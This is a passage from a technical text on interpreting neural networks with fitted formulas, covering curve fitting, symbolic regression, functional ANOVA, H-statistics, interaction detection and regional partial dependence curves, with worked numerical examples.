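For a line or a logarithm, least squares has one exact solution. Power and logistic formulas require a search that starts from a guess and can end at different parameter values. This has happened with scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of training data. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes tests in which different optimisers, or search procedures, reached notably different solutions from similar starting values, and changing the starting values could also alter the fit dramatically. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the optimiser determines which set the analyst gets. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reports that many papers do not state which optimiser or loss they used.

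With only one input, there is a simple way to fit a power function. One can fix the exponent at each of 200 values in turn, solve exactly for a and b, and keep the exponent with the smallest error. A plot of the error against the exponent also shows how well the curve determines the exponent.

The weights on the grid values matter as much as the choice of loss. The grid in the earlier mansion example is evenly spaced, so an unweighted fit would mainly describe the range with almost no houses. Weighting each value by the number of nearby cases corrects this, and a quantile grid has roughly the same effect without explicit weights.

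Claes and colleagues tried both approaches when training networks. They penalized the squared gap between the network's partial dependence and a formula, measuring the gap either at the x values in the data or on an even grid. On a simulated problem with only 50 training cases, the even grid worked better, even when its formula's parameters had to be estimated and the other method used the correct ones. But they knew the right family of formulas in advance, so the formula could correct the network where data were scarce. A formula that summarizes an existing network can't correct it, so extra weight on empty regions only makes the formula follow the network's extrapolations there.

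### Four points and five formulas

Suppose a network's curve has the values 0.00, 0.70, 1.38 and 2.09 at x = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The output rises by about 0.7 with each doubling, which suggests a logarithm. The usual measure of curve fit is R², the share of the variation in the curve's values that the formula reproduces. Least squares gives these results for five formulas:

| Formula | R² on the four points | Prediction at x = 64 |
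|---|---|---|
| a + bx | 0.92 | 17.8 |
| a + b√x | 0.98 | 8.0 |
| a + bx^0.2 | 0.997 | 5.3 |
| a + b ln x | 0.9999 | 4.2 |
| a + bx^(−0.1) | 0.999 | 3.8 |

With so few points, almost any rising formula has a high R², so an R² of 0.92 is weak evidence for the straight line. At x = 64, the line predicts more than four times as much as the logarithm. It is also too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which is a sign of the wrong family.

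The last formula fits nearly as well as the logarithm, but it levels off at about 11, while the logarithm rises without limit. The four points are not enough to determine whether the network's output levels off.

The parameters are even less certain than the predictions. The logarithm has a = 0.0 and b = 1.0, while a power function with an exponent of 0.01 gives practically the same curve with a = −99 and b = 99. Anyone comparing those coefficients between two networks would see a very large difference even though the curves are nearly the same.

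Leaving some points out of the fit and predicting them is a better test than R². If we fit only x = 1, 2 and 4, the straight line has an R² of 0.96, but it predicts 3.20 at x = 8, where the actual value is 2.09. The logarithm predicts 2.07. Leaving out an end of the range is a harder test than leaving out points in the middle, because on a smooth curve the neighbours of a missing point nearly determine its value. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026), which searches for formulas automatically, reports errors inside and outside the range used for fitting.

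Someone summarising a network can compute more points on the curve whenever they need them. At x = 16 the line predicts 4.5, the logarithm 2.8 and the formula with the ceiling 2.7, so computing the curve there would rule out the line but might not separate the other two. If the data include cases near x = 64, it makes sense to compute the curve there too. If they don't, the choice between the logarithm and the formula with the ceiling makes no practical difference, and the chosen formula should come with a stated range of x.

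Statisticians often choose between families using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter, so lower is better. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* compares four formulas on four sets of forgetting data, and every R² is at least 0.97. A simple power function had the best AIC on the data that Hermann Ebbinghaus collected in 1880, but the worst on two of the three later datasets. Two of the other formulas had identical errors on every dataset despite different parameters.

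AIC is less suitable for a computed curve, because it treats the gaps between formula and data as independent random noise. These gaps are mostly systematic, and the analyst chooses the number of points. Doubling that number roughly doubles the improvement in AIC from a closer fit but leaves the penalty per parameter unchanged, so with enough points almost any extra parameter will improve the AIC.

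### How certain the parameters are

The standard errors that fitting software prints have the same weakness. Adding grid values can make them as small as one likes, even though the network and the cases stay the same.

Resampling the cases gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. With a sample of 1,000 houses, each repetition draws 1,000 with replacement, averages their stored individual curves and fits the formula again. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the fitted parameters shows how much they depend on which houses were in the sample. Because the curves are already stored, this requires no further evaluations of the network.

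Resampling doesn't show how the parameters would change with another network trained on the same task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models with nearly identical accuracy can produce contradictory explanations, including effects of opposite sign for the same input. One network is enough for someone auditing that network, but someone who wants to learn about house prices from the curve should train several, with different random starting weights or different parts of the data, and fit the formula to each.

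A simple rule can then separate stable results from unstable ones. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* counts an input's importance as reliable only if it is positive on average and in at least four of five folds. One could apply the same rule to a slope. Plotting the fitted curves from all the networks together is also useful, because very different parameters can produce nearly identical curves, as with the exponent of 0.01.

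### Fitting line segments

When no smooth family fits, a few line segments often will. Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, describe an algorithm called pwlfit that chooses where to put the joints. It rests on the fact that, once the positions of the joints are fixed, least squares gives their best heights exactly. Only the positions need a search:

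1. Pick 100 candidate positions along x, spaced so that equal shares of the data lie between neighbours.
2. Try each candidate as the only joint, and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
3. Add the candidate that reduces the error most, solving again for all the heights, and repeat until there is one more joint than the desired number of segments.
4. Remove one joint at a time and replace it with the best available candidate, which may be the same one. Stop when nothing changes or after ten rounds.

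Five segments need six joints, and there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six positions out of 100. The step-by-step search tries only a tiny fraction of them, so it can miss the best combination, but it usually takes less than a second. For large datasets, pwlfit also replaces all the data between two neighbouring candidates with two artificial points that give exactly the same error, so the calculation never involves more than 198 points.

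The resulting curve is easy to read. In one example, a model predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. Its two-segment curve for age has heights of 3.13 at 18, 0.59 at 21 and −0.72 at 46, so the score falls by about 0.85 per year until 21 and by about 0.05 per year between 21 and 46. pwlfit keeps the curve flat beyond the outermost joints, so in the four-point example it would predict 2.09 at x = 64.

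Ravina and colleagues tested the method on tree ensembles in which each tree uses only one input. Replacing every curve with a five-segment version barely changed the accuracy. On a search-ranking benchmark with 136 inputs, the ranking score (higher is better) fell from 0.442 to 0.441. Training a model made of five-segment curves directly on the data gave only 0.405, so training a flexible model first and simplifying it afterwards worked better.

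The method did worse on data from the Chrome Web Store, where the score fell from 0.460 to 0.454. To find the cause, the researchers replaced one curve at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on validation data. Two inputs with erratic curves accounted for about half of the gap. The researchers regard such erratic behaviour as uninterpretable and suggest that losing it is a reason to doubt the original model rather than the method. That is reasonable if the model can still be changed, but a summary of a network already in use has to include the erratic behaviour.

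These results are less reassuring for deep networks. In an additive tree ensemble, the curve for an input captures that input's whole effect on the prediction, so a close fit to the curve guarantees similar predictions. A network's partial dependence curve leaves out interactions between inputs. On the same ranking benchmark, a tree ensemble with interactions scored 0.485, so restricting the model to an additive form reduced accuracy far more than replacing its curves with line segments did.

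Even if the underlying curve bends smoothly, the algorithm has to put a joint somewhere, and its position depends on the number of segments and on where the data lie. So the joint at 21 does not by itself show that the model has a threshold at that age. The optional constraint that a curve only rise or only fall can also mislead, because it would remove a real dip from the summary.

### Searching over formulas

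Symbolic regression searches for the form of the formula as well as its parameters. The user supplies a library of building blocks, such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and sines. Most programs then use genetic programming, which starts with a population of random formulas, changes and recombines them, scores each one against the data and carries the better ones forward. Each formula also has a complexity score, which counts its parts. In the popular program PySR, 3x + a has a complexity of 5 because it contains three numbers or variables and two operations. The program returns the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, and the user chooses how much complexity to accept.

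The search can be slow on large datasets. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) reports a median of 11.8 hours per problem for Operon, one of the fastest programs of this kind, on a million data points. A one-input curve with 50 grid values is a far smaller problem, so the main difficulty is choosing among the formulas the search returns.

The formula a search returns depends on which functions are in its library. Gao and colleagues mention an equation for friction in pipes whose exact solution requires the Lambert W function. A search without it in the library returned logarithms that approximate it. A logarithm in the result may therefore mean only that the library contained no closer match.

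Gao and colleagues' method, MorphingNet, trains a network whose units can change gradually from one kind of function into another. It uses a library only afterwards, to shorten the result. In one case, this step reduced a trained formula with 48 operations and 519 constants to 0.796 · e^(z₂) · sin z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of the inputs. They point out that some of the network's units can't represent a sine exactly and use ratios of polynomials instead. Two formulas can therefore behave almost identically even though only one contains a sine.

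An excellent fit is weak evidence that the search has found the right formula. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports tests on known scientific laws in which programs found formulas with an R² at or close to 1, but only one program recovered one of the equations that follow from first principles. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that formulas with similar overall accuracy can err on different cases, so a plot of the errors is more informative than the total error.

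More data may not identify a single formula for a network's curve. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) argues that its approach identifies the formula that generated the data when the data are unlimited, but that several quite different formulas are about equally plausible near the limit of what the data can determine. A network's curve, however, usually isn't generated by a short formula, so with more grid values the search would find longer and longer formulas that follow the curve more closely.

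It therefore makes sense to repeat the search and compare the resulting formulas at points between the grid values. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) ran PySR 25 times on data from nuclear collisions. Some formulas had similar accuracy and complexity but visibly different shapes, and among these the researchers chose the one closest to a deep network trained on the same problem. When the formula is meant to summarize a network, closeness to that network is the natural criterion from the start.

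### Counting particles in a jet

In particle physics, *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) shows both how well a fitted formula can work and how little its individual terms may mean. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, narrow sprays of particles that start from a quark or a gluon. Jets from gluons usually contain more particles. The paper studies networks that estimate the probability that a jet came from a quark. It uses simulated jets, half of them from quarks.

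For the number of particles, n, they trained a new network that received only n, and then used PySR to approximate its output. The formulas therefore describe how well n alone separates quarks from gluons, rather than how a network with more information uses n. These are five of the formulas, with the probabilities they give for jets of 20 and 60 particles:

| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Calibration error | n = 20 | n = 60 |
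|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.7/n | 0.029 | 11.3 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 4 | tanh(22.3/n) | 0.017 | 12.2 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 5 | tanh(850.9/n²) | 0.0009 | 3.4 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 8 | tanh³(681.83(0.014 + 1/n)²) | 0.00025 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.94 tanh(21036(0.005 + 1/n)³) | 0.00004 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its positive argument grows, so it keeps the result within the range of a probability. The simplest formula lacks this limit and gives 1.77 for a jet of ten particles. The loss measures the distance from the one-input network's output, and it falls by a factor of about 700 from the first row to the last. The calibration error measures the gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies of quark jets. It rises slightly at complexity 4, although the loss falls there, and then drops to about a tenth of its initial value.

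A third measure, the AUC, is 0.839 for every formula in the table. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen quark jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen gluon jet, so it depends only on the order of the scores. All five formulas fall as n rises, so they put the jets in the same order. Someone comparing them by AUC alone would choose 17.7/n and could be badly wrong about the probabilities.

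The one-input fits are also a poor guide to which inputs are useful together. A ratio that describes how energy spreads around the jet's axis reaches an AUC of only 0.637 by itself. When Vent and colleagues combined it with the number of particles, the AUC rose to 0.860, a larger gain than any other second input gave.

Five runs of the search on seven inputs at once, with the complexity fixed at 26, produced five different formulas. Each had an AUC of 0.874, the same as a network trained on those inputs, and the distributions of the formulas' scores were almost indistinguishable. The formulas may still give different scores to the same jet, but their overall performance gives no reason to prefer one over another.

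All five formulas use the same five inputs but combine them very differently. The first adds a separate term for the number of particles n, 0.56/n, to terms in the other inputs. The fourth multiplies (n − 0.12)² by terms in all four other inputs. A physicist with only the first formula might conclude that the particle count contributes separately from the other inputs, while one with only the fourth might conclude that its effect depends on them.

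Even an input's absence from every formula is hard to interpret. Fragmentation entropy, which measures how evenly the jet's momentum is divided among its particles, appears in none of them, although it reaches an AUC of 0.828 by itself. It was probably left out because it overlaps with the particle count and would have added too little to justify a more complex formula.

The same caution applies to the one-input formulas. The power of 1/n goes from 1 to 2 to 3 as the allowed complexity increases, so the cube in the most accurate formula isn't evidence of an inverse-cube law. The researchers also chose tanh themselves, after trying several bounded functions and finding that it gave shorter and better-calibrated formulas. They allowed no other bounded function in the later searches, partly because PySR tends to keep building on whichever function it finds first.

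In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) argues that reproducing a network's output is different from interpreting the network. In one experiment, the data had four inputs and two classes. Both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1 in one class and below 1 in the other, so either product was enough to separate the classes. A formula fitted directly to the classes used only x₁x₂, while the network's output followed the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

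The direct fit used the correct classes rather than the network's outputs, so the experiment shows only that a formula can solve the same task using different inputs, which is a narrower claim than Wetzel's. Wetzel recovered the sum by matching the direction in which the network's output increases fastest at each point. This cannot help with a single input, where the only possible directions are up and down.

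For a one-input curve, reporting a formula's values is safer than interpreting its terms. The three most accurate formulas in the table have different powers and constants, but in all three the probability of a quark falls from about 95% at 20 particles to about 20% at 60.

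## Measuring what the curve leaves out

Fidelity is the share of the variation in a network's output that a formula reproduces. It can be very low even when the formula matches the network's curve at every point.

A function of two inputs shows the difference. Let f = x + 2xz, where x is uniform between −1 and 1, and z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x. The output is 3x when z is +1 and −x when z is −1. Partial dependence averages these two lines to give x, and a linear formula fits that curve with an R² of 1.

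But no case follows the line, because raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3 in half the cases and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half. The output has a variance of 5/3. If we predict it with the line x, the errors are 2xz, which have a variance of 4/3. The line therefore accounts for only 20% of the output's variance.

Without the first term, the function is f = 2xz. The individual slopes are 2 and −2, so the average curve is flat and accounts for none of the variance, even though x affects the output in every case. Goldstein and colleagues' simulation had the same problem.

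Importance scores based on the average curve fail here too. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) describes one such score, the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, and warns that averaging can blur interactions. The score is 0.58 for x + 2xz and 0 for 2xz. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error from shuffling x among the cases. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that this measure includes interactions. If an input has high permutation importance but a flat curve, the curve may therefore be leaving out interactions.

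### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions. For independent inputs, each step averages over the inputs it leaves out and then subtracts the simpler parts, as *GRANITE* (2026) describes:

1. Average the output over all cases. This is the constant, f₀.
2. For each input, average the output over all the other inputs and subtract f₀. This is the input's main effect. For x it is PD(x) − f₀.
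3. For each pair of inputs, average over the inputs outside the pair, then subtract f₀ and the two main effects. The remainder is the interaction of the pair.
4. Do the same for groups of three inputs and so on, until the parts add up to f.

For f = x + 2xz, the constant is 0 and the main effect of x is x. The main effect of z is 0, because x averages to 0. The interaction is 2xz.

Each part averages to zero over any one of its inputs. With independent inputs, this makes the parts uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the output:

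Var(f) = V_x + V_z + V_xz

In the example, this is 5/3 = 1/3 + 0 + 4/3.

A network with ten inputs splits into 1,024 parts, but a one-input summary needs only four, because we can treat all the inputs other than x as one block z. V_z then covers everything that does not involve x, and V_xz covers every interaction between x and the other inputs. The ratio V_x / Var(f) is the first-order Sobol' index. *Beyond Global Importance* (Kozlova, Helo and colleagues, 2026) describes this index along with other measures from sensitivity analysis.

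This ratio can be low because other inputs matter more. For example, if f = x + 10w, where w is uniform between −1 and 1, the line x accounts for 1% of the variance, even though it describes the effect of x perfectly for every value of w. The ratio V_x / (V_x + V_xz) better measures whether the curve represents the effect of x, because it ignores variation unrelated to x. It is 100% for x + 10w and 20% for x + 2xz.

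Main effects can account for most of a trained network's output. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on each of six datasets and rebuilt its outputs. On three datasets they used main effects alone, which reproduced 88% of the variance for California house prices, 89% for superconductors and 94% for census incomes. On the other three they also used the effects of pairs of inputs, and reproduced between 91% and 99%.

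These figures cover all the main effects together, so the share for one input will usually be much smaller. Some of the missing variance is approximation error. On the house-price data, the same procedure reproduced only 94% of the output of a network that has no interactions by design.

### What correlation does to the decomposition

When inputs are correlated, the variances of the effects no longer sum to the variance of the output, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) also notes. Take f = x + z again, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The two main effects each have a variance of 1, but the output has a variance of 3.8 because x and z tend to be high or low together.

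The share of the variance that x accounts for then depends on how it is measured. The variance of its main effect is 26% of the total. Predicting the output with the line x accounts for 74%, and the best prediction from x alone, 1.9x, accounts for 95%. If the inputs were independent, all three figures would be equal.

Fidelity can even be negative when the correlation is negative. If the correlation is −0.9, the output has a variance of only 0.2, while the errors of the line x have a variance of 1, so fidelity is −400%, although the line is exactly the effect of x in every case.

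Using conditional means as the main effects does not help. If x and z have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional means of f = x + z are 1.9x and 1.9z. Subtracting both from f leaves −0.9(x + z), which would be counted as an interaction even though f has none.

A generalised functional ANOVA, which Hooker formulated as an optimisation problem in 2007, covers this situation. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs. For f = x + z, it correctly gives main effects x and z and no interaction, but the main effects are still correlated, so their variances don't add up to the total variance.

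For a long time, this version was hard to compute. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for categorical inputs, however the inputs depend on one another. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* covers continuous inputs, but its theory assumes that every combination of values within their ranges can occur. Housing data with no one-room flats of 300 square metres would violate that assumption.

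### The H-statistic

The best-known measure of interaction comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. They developed it for a model built from decision rules, but it needs only a model's outputs. For the input of interest x, it is

H² = Σᵢ [f(xᵢ, zᵢ) − PD(xᵢ) − PD_z(zᵢ)]² / Σᵢ f(xᵢ, zᵢ)²

after shifting each of the three functions so that it averages zero over the cases. PD_z(zᵢ) is the average output when z stays as it is in case i and x takes each of its values in the data. If x has no interactions, the output is the sum of the two partial dependence functions, and H² is 0.

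For f = x + 2xz, subtracting the two functions leaves 2xz, so H² is 4/3 divided by 5/3, or 0.8. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) and some other sources instead report the square root, which is 0.89 here. Values from two sources are directly comparable only if both report the same quantity.

H² takes little extra computation if the individual curves are already stored on a quantile grid. PD_z(zᵢ) is approximately the average height of case i's curve, so the only new evaluations needed are the network's ordinary outputs for the n cases.

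Friedman and Popescu define a pairwise H² to identify which inputs x interacts with, since a high H² for x alone doesn't identify them. This version replaces f with the joint partial dependence on two inputs, which is the average output when both take given values. The pairwise H² is the share of that function's variance that the two inputs' separate curves don't account for. Friedman and Popescu suggest computing H² for each important input first, then testing pairs only for the inputs that interact.

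### The spread of the individual curves

Another measure uses the individual curves directly. After subtracting each curve's own average, one calculates how far the curves typically lie from their common average:

S = √[(1/nK) Σᵢ Σₖ (cᵢ(xₖ) − c̄(xₖ))²]

Here cᵢ is the centred curve of case i, and c̄ is the average of the centred curves. In the example, the centred curves are 3x and −x, and each lies 2|x| away from the average curve. S is √(4/3), or about 1.15. The average curve has a standard deviation of 0.58, so individual cases deviate from it twice as much as it varies.

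*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses this measure to find inputs that need more than one curve. The square root puts S in the units of the output, such as money for house prices, which makes it easier to interpret than H². If the inputs are independent, S² equals V_xz, so H² is S² divided by the variance of the output.

The spread depends on how we centre the curves. If we instead shift them all to meet at x = −1, as one might for a plot, the spread doubles to 2.31. Both methods remove everything unrelated to x, so both numbers are valid, but they are not comparable.

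The overall spread also does not show where along x the curves differ. The centred curves in the example cross at x = 0, so their spread there is zero, even though x and z interact at that point too. Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the curves' slopes below the slopes themselves. In the example, this standard deviation would be 2 at every value of x.

Finally, an interaction raises the spread for every input involved. In this example, the spread for z is also 1.15, even though z has no main effect.

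### How these measures can mislead

Small changes to the example show how differently the measures can behave. Here w is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of x and z:

| Function | Slopes of individual curves for x | Variance from x alone | H² for x | Spread S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2xz | 3 and −1 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 5x + 2xz | 7 and 3 | 86% | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| x + 2xz + 10w | 3 and −1 | 1% | 0.04 | 1.15 |
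| x + 10w | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01x + 0.02xz | 0.03 and −0.01 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the individual slopes have opposite signs even though H² is only 0.04. The high H² in the last row comes from an effect that may be far too small to matter. The spread avoids both problems, but it has to be compared with the curve. If the spread is 1.15, a curve with a slope of 1 is nearly useless, but one with a slope of 5 at least gets the direction right in every case.

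The pairwise H² is especially unreliable for inputs with little effect. *REPID* (2022) proves that main effects cancel in the numerator of H² but remain in the denominator. Two inputs with almost no main effects can therefore have a high H² from a tiny interaction.

This happens in practice on a standard test function with ten inputs. Five have no effect on the outcome, and the only interaction is between x₁ and x₂. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) trained boosted trees on data from this function, and H was higher for two pairs of irrelevant inputs than for the true interaction. With a random forest, *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also found many strong interactions among the irrelevant inputs. Most of them disappeared when the researchers left out the denominator, but a moderate false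 interaction appeared when they made two of the relevant inputs correlated.

These values probably described the models accurately. If a model is exactly additive, H² is zero on any sample, so the trees must have learned some weak interactions from noise. Friedman and Popescu had already warned that a pairwise H² does not reflect how important an interaction is to the whole model. They suggested dividing by the variance of the model's output instead.

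The estimate of H² can also be unstable when computed on a random subsample to save time, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out. H² can also exceed 1. For f = xz − x², where x and z are standard normal with correlation 0.9, H² is about 8.6. The two terms nearly cancel in the actual data, so the output has much less variance than the interaction.

Telling an interaction from noise requires knowing what values of H² to expect without one. Friedman and Popescu's procedure fits an additive model, then shuffles that model's errors among the cases and adds them to its predictions to create artificial outcomes. It trains the full model on these outcomes and computes H². Repeating the shuffling and training many times shows how large H² gets when there is no true interaction.

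*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* proposes a similar test, called PINT, for the spread of the curves. It shuffles the outcomes themselves, so the retrained models have no real effects to learn. Both tests require training the model many times, which is often impractical for a large network. They are also unnecessary for auditing one finished network, because even an interaction it learned from noise matters.

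Other measures of heterogeneity can miss an effect that changes direction. Kozlova and colleagues divide the cases into regions and measure how much the relative importance of the inputs changes between them. If x accounts for 80% of the importance in one region and 20% in another, and a second input accounts for the rest, their index is 0.6. But if we divide the cases by z in f = x + 2xz, x is the only input that varies within each region, so it accounts for all of the importance in both. The index is therefore 0, even though the slope in x goes from 3 to −1.

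### Interaction detection inside networks

All the measures described so far use only the model's outputs. Researchers have also tried to find interactions from a network's weights or derivatives. Two such methods, from 2017 and 2020, are now mainly of historical interest.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection. The method is based on the observation that two inputs can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit, a part of the network that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. For each unit in the first layer, the method multiplies the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights by an upper bound on the unit's influence, calculated from the weights of the later layers. It then adds up these products to score the interaction between the two inputs.

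On ten artificial functions, the method ranked interacting pairs above other pairs with an average AUC of 0.92. Friedman and Popescu's program, RuleFit, scored 0.76 with its version of H. This only partly compares the two measures, because RuleFit computes H on its own rules rather than on the network.

Two inputs that share a hidden unit don't always interact. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If x and z are between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x + z + 10) is x + z + 10, which has no interaction. The method would still report one because both weights are 1.

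Tsang and colleagues found a related problem in which the network used shared units to represent main effects. They added a small separate network for each input to absorb these effects. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, where the separate networks absorbed part of a true interaction.

Second derivatives measure interaction more directly. The derivative ∂²f/∂x∂z is the rate at which the slope in x changes with z, and it is 2 everywhere for f = x + 2xz. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even if its inputs interact strongly.

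*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which solves this problem by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. The method then adds up second derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the case in question. The output can be flat around the case itself, so second derivatives taken only there could miss the interaction.

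Unlike Neural Interaction Detection, the method works on the networks behind language models. In one example, two networks classified the sentiment of "this movie was not bad". The method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the network that correctly classified the sentence as positive. In the other network, which classified it as negative, the interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

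Integrated Hessians and functional ANOVA define main effects differently, so their values aren't interchangeable. For example, f = x + 2xz outputs 3 at x = 1 and z = 1. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, Integrated Hessians assigns 1.5 to x alone, 0.5 to z alone and 1 to their interaction, while functional ANOVA assigns 1, 0 and 2.

*SmoothHess* (2023) measures interactions in a ReLU network by smoothing the network around a given case, using only gradients. The amount of calculation grows with the square of the number of inputs, reaching about 10 billion entries for a typical image. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that methods based on Shapley values are now the largest group for individual predictions, and that researchers have scaled the search for a few important interactions to large language models. It also points out that a negative interaction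 can mean either that two inputs substitute for each other or that one switches the other off, and that these methods don't distinguish between the two.

For a one-input curve, the most useful successor is probably *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026), because it identifies both the interacting inputs and the form of the interaction. It computes slopes in x for the cases in each interval, much as ALE does, then fits an additive model that predicts those slopes from the other inputs. In the example, the slope is 1 + 2z in every interval, so SAILS would find that z changes the slope equally along the whole range of x. The method needs only the network's outputs, but it is less reliable when inputs are strongly correlated or when three or more interact.

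### What to report beside a fitted curve

A fitted formula should come with at least its curve fit, its fidelity and some measure of how much individual cases differ from it. For f = x + 2xz, such a report could look like this:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| R² of the formula on the average curve | 1.00 |
| Share of the output's variance that the formula reproduces | 20% |
| Main effect as a share of all variance involving x | 20% |
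| H² for x | 0.80 |
| Spread of the centred individual curves | 1.15 |
| Standard deviation of the average curve | 0.58 |
| Slopes of the individual curves | 3 in half the cases, −1 in the other half |

The last row is the easiest to interpret correctly. For a real network, it could give the 10th and 90th percentiles of the slopes and the share of cases in which the output moves in the opposite direction to the curve. The report should also name the output scale, since some interactions vanish on another scale. It should give the range of each measure across resamples of the cases.

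There is no agreed threshold above which H² indicates a strong interaction. *VINE* (2019), which groups similar individual curves, did not need one because its evaluation used only the ranking of the pairs. A universal threshold would not make sense, because the same interaction had H² values of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.04 in the earlier table, depending on what else was in the function.

The spread has no universal cut-off either, but it can be judged against the intended use. A formula for house prices that is typically off by £2,000 for an individual house is good enough for a rough valuation, but not for deciding whether to build an extension that adds £1,000 to the average price. A bank that tells applicants a higher income will improve their score needs a stricter check of how many applicants' scores would fall instead.

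## What to do when one curve is not enough

For f = x + 2xz, where z is +1 or −1, the average curve has a slope of 1, but every case has a slope of 3 or −1. The simplest remedy is to draw two curves, one for z = 1 and one for z = −1. Each curve matches its cases exactly, and the reader has to learn only one extra line and one condition. With a real network, it is harder to tell which cases belong together, and sometimes no small set of curves is enough.

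### Splitting the cases into regions

A regional curve averages only the cases in one part of the input space, such as the houses in good districts. *REPID* finds the regions with a decision tree. An ordinary tree groups cases with similar outcomes, but this one groups cases whose individual curves have similar shapes:

1. Subtract each individual curve's own average from it, so that only its shape matters.
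2. Pick one of the other inputs and a threshold, and divide the cases into those above the threshold and the rest.
3. Average the centred curves in each group and measure how far the group's curves lie from that average.
4. Try every other input and every threshold, and keep the split with the smallest total distance.
5. Split the resulting groups in the same way until a stopping rule applies.

The distance is the square of the spread S from the previous section, calculated within each group and weighted by the number of cases in that group. The search needs no further runs of the network if the individual curves are already stored.

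*REPID* includes a simulation with 500 cases in which the input of interest has a straight-line effect, with a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16 depending on two other inputs. The researchers trained a random forest on the data. The tree used to group the curves split first on the input with the stronger interaction, which removed 83.5% of the squared spread. Splitting both groups on the other input removed another 14% and left four regions with nearly parallel curves.

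The results are less tidy on real data. On records of 891 Titanic passengers, a random forest's average survival probability falls with age until about 20 and then levels off. The regional curves show that this pattern mainly describes men in second and third class. The prediction is high at every age for women in those two classes who paid a high fare, and for women in the better classes generally. Even with up to three levels of splits in the tree, and so up to eight curves, more than a third of the squared spread remained.

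*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* generalises REPID as GADGET. GADGET can find regions for several inputs of interest at once, and can compare the local slopes used in ALE instead of the individual curves. With one input of interest and individual curves, it is the same as REPID. In one test, a small neural network learned an effect with a slope of 3 when another input was above 0 and −3 otherwise. GADGET split that other input at −0.003 and removed 98.6% of the squared spread.

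An older method, *VINE*, works in the opposite order. It first clusters the individual curves by their slopes, without using the other inputs. For each cluster, it then finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates that cluster from the remaining cases. It merges two clusters if their questions are about the same input, in the same direction, and their thresholds differ by at most 5% of that input's range. On hourly bicycle rentals, this produced a separate curve for weekends and holidays, without the rush-hour peaks of working days.

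With this order, a cluster may not correspond to any simple question, and the rules can overlap or leave some cases without a curve. When *REPID* applied VINE to its own simulated data, the result depended on the number of clusters. Two clusters gave a sensible division, but five merged into three groups, two of which still mixed curves with clearly different slopes. A tree is better suited to fitting formulas because it puts every case in exactly one region.

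Regional curves for several inputs don't simply add up to the model's output. *VINE* tested fidelity by adding the contributions from all the inputs' curves, and on two of three datasets its cluster curves matched the model better than each case's own individual curves. The paper suggests that unrealistic combinations of inputs may distort the individual curves. Another likely reason is that adding them counts every interaction twice. For f = x + 2xz, the centred individual curves contribute x + 2xz for x and 2xz for z, which sum to x + 4xz. This sum is exactly as far from the true output as the average curve is.

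For one input, eight regions with a logarithm in each require 16 parameters and seven thresholds, which is already a lot for something meant to be readable.

### Splits that follow noise or a stand-in

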